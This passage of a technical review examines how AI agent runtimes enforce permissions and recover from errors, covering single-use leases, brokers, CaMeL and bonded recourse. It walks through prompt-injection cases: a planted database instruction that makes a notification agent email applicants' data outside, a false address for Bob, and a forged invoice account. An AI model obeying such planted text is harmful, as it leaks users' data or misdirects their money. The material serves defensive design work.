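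A wider review, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), found a similar imbalance. It concluded that the evidence up to the end of August 2026 is more convincing about agents' growing means of acting than about their authorization or their recovery from errors.

### Permissions that work only once

Move's linear capabilities, such as the bank credit, work only once because nobody can copy them. The credit and the money are also on the same ledger, so one transaction can use up the credit and pay out the money.

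A model can't hold a permission in this way, because it handles text, which anyone can copy. The real permission has to stay outside the model, in software that records whether somebody has used it. Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, describes a runtime, the software that runs agents and makes their calls, with one-use permissions called leases. Suppose Alice approves a single payment to her plumber:

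1. In one database transaction, the runtime checks the permission, reserves the lease and records the payment it is about to make.
2. It rechecks anything that may have changed and sends the request to the bank.
3. It records the outcome as successful, failed or unknown.
4. It marks the lease as used. If it can establish that the request was never sent, it makes the lease available again.

If the model requests the payment twice, the second request fails however the model words it. A crash between steps 2 and 3 is harder to handle, because the bank may have paid the plumber before the runtime received a reply. Retrying could pay the plumber twice, and not retrying could leave the plumber unpaid. Zhang's runtime treats the lease as used and doesn't repeat the request automatically. Unless the bank can confirm the outcome, a person has to resolve it. Zhang therefore says the design is "not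 an exactly-once theorem".

The bank's payment can't be part of the runtime's database transaction, so a stronger guarantee needs the bank's cooperation. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, set out what single-use permissions require when the resource belongs to an outside service:

- Every request goes through a broker, because a second route would bypass the record of what has been used.
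- The broker keeps the service's credential and gives the agent only a reference that works through the broker.
- The service includes the operation's identifier in its receipt and can report later whether the operation took effect.

A payment service can offer all this. A website that an agent operates by clicking may offer none of it.

Zhu and Wang focus mainly on purchases that give an agent new powers. Suppose a user lets an agent spend $20 on a read-only server. The agent pays the right price to the right seller but receives a server with an administrator's credential. Checks on the payment would find nothing wrong. Their system quarantines a purchase until it has established what the purchase allows the agent to do. In a test with Docker, a program that runs software in isolated containers, none of 16 unsafe cases led to an unauthorized start.

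Zhang tested the runtime on 33 scripted tasks, and none of the 119 effects it recorded was unauthorized. A simple wrapper around the same tools allowed 20 unauthorized effects out of 29. The wrapper deliberately lacked the runtime's checks, so the comparison shows that the checks work but not that the runtime is better than other careful designs. In 12 further runs with a real model, the runtime completed every task safely, but all 12 used the same model.

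### CaMeL

Attenuation and leases limit what an agent can do after a stranger's text has misled it. CaMeL, a system Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps such text away from the model that chooses the actions. It builds on Willison's proposal to divide an agent between two models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that a planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program, but never sees what the tools return. A reading model extracts information from the untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.

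Suppose Alice asks the agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and tell him about a meeting. The planning model writes a program with three steps:

1. Read the messages in the channel.
2. Ask the reading model for Bob's address.
3. Send "Meeting at 3pm" to that address.

If a stranger posts an instruction to send them the payroll, the agent won't carry it out, because the program contains no such step and the reading model can't add one. But the stranger could also post a false address for Bob, and the agent would then send the message to the wrong person even though it followed the plan correctly.

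CaMeL tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A policy checks these tags before each tool call and could, for example, block a message to an address that came from an untrusted source. The CaMeL paper calls the tags "capabilities", but they are labels on data and, unlike Hardy's capabilities, do not give anyone access to a resource.

CaMeL can also restrict untrusted input at a known point, the boundary between its two models, just as SeRIF's compiler can at a contract's public functions.

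Agents complete fewer tasks with this protection. On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77%, compared with 84% for an agent without defenses, according to Tallam. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes tasks that don't fit the design because the untrusted data sets out the steps. If Alice asks the agent to follow the instructions in a colleague's document, the planning model can't write the program without reading the document. Policies are also hard to write for agents that click on a screen, because the meaning of a click depends on what is at that spot. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) adds that CaMeL offers no sound guarantee for agents that write and run arbitrary programs.

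CaMeL's policies check each tool call only when the program reaches it. CaMeLoT adds a check of the whole plan before any tool runs, much as Move checks bytecode in advance. For example, a security team may require approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeLoT works out the possible paths through the plan and searches for one that disconnects the computer without approval. If it finds one, the planning model can revise the plan before the agent has done anything. CaMeLoT can't determine in advance how many times a loop will run, so it checks every possibility and may reject some safe plans.

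### Protected agents that fail together

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, showed that agents can each run CaMeL and still fail as a group. The researchers asked an orchestrator, which could call a database agent and a notification agent, to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all job applicants. They had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' data to an outside address.

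The orchestrator got the records, had its reading model summarize them, and asked the notification agent to send the summary to Julie. The summary contained the planted instruction. Because the notification agent treated the orchestrator's whole message as its user's request, its planning model read the instruction and added an email to the outside address.

Each agent had applied CaMeL's rules correctly. The orchestrator treated the database text as untrusted data, but the notification agent received it as part of a trusted request. The combination of contracts in the Uniswap example failed in a similar way.

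The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, separates each message between agents into instructions and data. The receiving agent's planning model sees only the instructions. They tested it on a version of AgentDojo with several agents:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

Ordinary CaMeL stopped nearly all these attacks, so Multi-CaMeL added little protection on this benchmark. The Slack demonstration shows that an attacker who targets the boundary between agents can still get past ordinary CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL reduced the agents' performance on legitimate tasks, but the loss was modest for the strongest of the five models tested and tended to be smaller for more capable models. The researchers ran CaMeL without any policies on the tags, so the results do not cover attacks like the false address for Bob.

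### What an agent can undo

A blockchain can undo a failed transaction because it controls all the records the transaction changed, and no other transaction can build on those changes before they are final. An email ends up on somebody else's computer, where the sender's software can't remove it. After a bank payment, the payer can ask for the money back, but the recipient may already have spent it.

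Database designers have long used "sagas" for work that can't fit into one transaction. A saga divides the work into steps and pairs each step with a compensating action. Suppose an agent books Alice a flight and a hotel room, then finds that the conference is full. It cancels the room and then the flight. Alice is roughly back where she started, but she may have paid cancellation fees, and another traveler may have missed the last room while she held it. Developers already write similar code for blockchains with queued messages.

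Tallam's architecture classifies actions by whether the agent can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all. Actions in the last group, such as bank transfers, need explicit approval. Tallam leaves open how to design tasks so that irreversible actions wait until the agent has checked everything it can still reverse. Such a design would resemble checks-effects-interactions, in which a contract finishes its own work before calling another contract. It would help less with a task that has two irreversible steps, because one has to come first.

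Compensation can also conflict with single-use permissions. An agent with a lease to book one flight has already used that lease by the time it needs to cancel the booking. In Tallam's design, permission for an action includes permission to compensate for it, whereas Zhang would require separate authorization. Separate authorization is slower but probably safer, since a compensating action can also do damage. For example, an agent that restores an old copy of a file may erase another agent's newer work.

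A refund can be an incomplete remedy too. Zhu and Wang point out that an agent may get a refund for a credential that continues to work afterward.

### Bonded recourse

Some harm remains even after a system has done what it can to recover. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes paying for it from a deposit that the agent's operator locks in a smart contract before the agent acts. The terms specify what the agent may change, how the operator will recover from a mistake, what counts as evidence and how much a customer can claim. If the agent deletes too many rows from a database, the operator first restores a backup, and the contract then pays for the remaining loss up to a cap. In the paper's main example, the cap is $1,000 and the deposit is $10,000.

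The proposal excludes leaked data and irreversible transfers, such as a private email sent to the wrong person or a final payment to a thief, because nobody can reliably recover from them or limit the harm in advance.

In a simulation, bonded recourse reduced uncompensated harm by 49.8% compared with permission checks and local recovery. Payouts account for only part of the reduction. In one run, uncompensated harm fell from 5,000 units to 2,470. Payouts covered 1,198 units of the difference, and the other 1,332 came from not running some of the actions.

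Ordinary escrow, in which one company holds the deposit, reduced harm by exactly the same amount as the smart contract under the same payout rules. The smart contract's advantage is that the operator can't refuse to pay a valid claim, which matters when the parties don't trust a single company to hold the money. But the contract relies on outsiders to challenge false claims. When nobody challenged them in the simulation, losses rose about fivefold. The deposit can also run out. A deposit of ten times the cap covered eight failures at once but not sixteen, and an agent that repeats one mistake for many customers could cause sixteen.

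### Is enforcement outside the model enough?

Dantuluri and Sundi want designers to assume that an attacker fully controls the model. A system is then well governed if the agent still can't exceed the authority that somebody explicitly gave it. Filters for injected instructions can't guarantee this because they catch only some of them. A broker that checks every call and ignores the model's reasoning can enforce a firm limit. Tallam and Zhang also control an agent's actions without relying on the model to recognize an attack.

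The objection is that an agent can use a valid, narrow credential for a purpose the user never intended. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) states the problem formally. Whoever holds a token can use all its privileges, and holding it doesn't show that a particular use continues the original request.

Suppose Alice asks her agent to pay the plumber's invoice and gives it a lease for one payment of up to $500. An attacker has sent her a copy of the invoice with a different account number, and the agent pays $480 into that account. The lease was genuine and unexpired, the agent used it only once, and the payment was within the limit. Attenuation would not have helped either, because every agent in the chain needed permission to make the payment.

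Dantuluri and Sundi's own definition of a confused deputy attack supports the objection: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." Their broker blocked the example of this attack they tested. But a broker that checks only whether the agent has authority can't block a misuse that stays within that authority. Their results support the claim that a broker limits the damage, since the attacker gets no more power than the task required.

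Software outside the model could still stop the payment to the wrong account if it checked more than whether the agent had permission to pay. The lease could name the plumber's account, or a policy could use CaMeL's tags to reject account numbers that came from an email. Both sides can agree that the model shouldn't have the final say, so much of their disagreement is about what the outside software should check.

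Checking where information came from doesn't catch false information from a source the user chose. If the plumber's genuine invoice charges for work that nobody did, it still passes the check, because the account number and the amount both come from the source Alice chose. bZx had a similar problem when it relied on prices from exchanges it had chosen. Somebody also has to express the user's purpose in a form that software can check, which is feasible for "pay this invoice" but much harder for "deal with my inbox".

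A firm limit must be enforced outside the model, because a hijacked model can ignore any limit that exists only in its instructions. This enforcement is sufficient only if the permission describes the user's purpose closely enough and the agent acts on true information.

### When the enforcing software is wrong

Even a well-chosen limit depends on the software that enforces it. On Flow, faults in the runtime let an attacker copy tokens despite Cadence's resource types.

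Agent runtimes also depend on a lot of software. Zhang's list of what Agent libOS has to trust includes the Python interpreter, the database, the operating system and the person who approves requests. A tool server on the user's machine runs as an ordinary program, and Agent libOS doesn't isolate it from the rest of the machine. In Tallam's architecture, an attacker who took over the reasoning plane would control every decision. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker rejected all 200,000 forged tokens in one test but accepted a stolen token from an attacker who could impersonate the token's owner.

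The records that would reveal such a failure also need protection. In one of Tallam's tests, each log entry contained a fingerprint of the one before it, which exposed 88.2% of deletions. The undetected deletions removed entries from the end of the log, which no later entry referred to. Regularly saving a signed fingerprint of the latest entry raised detection to 100%.

On Flow, adding up the tokens in every account would have revealed the copies, because that check doesn't rely on the rule against copying. A company that uses agents could similarly compare its bank statement with the runtime's record of leases. A payment without a matching lease would suggest that something had bypassed the runtime, although by then the money would be gone.
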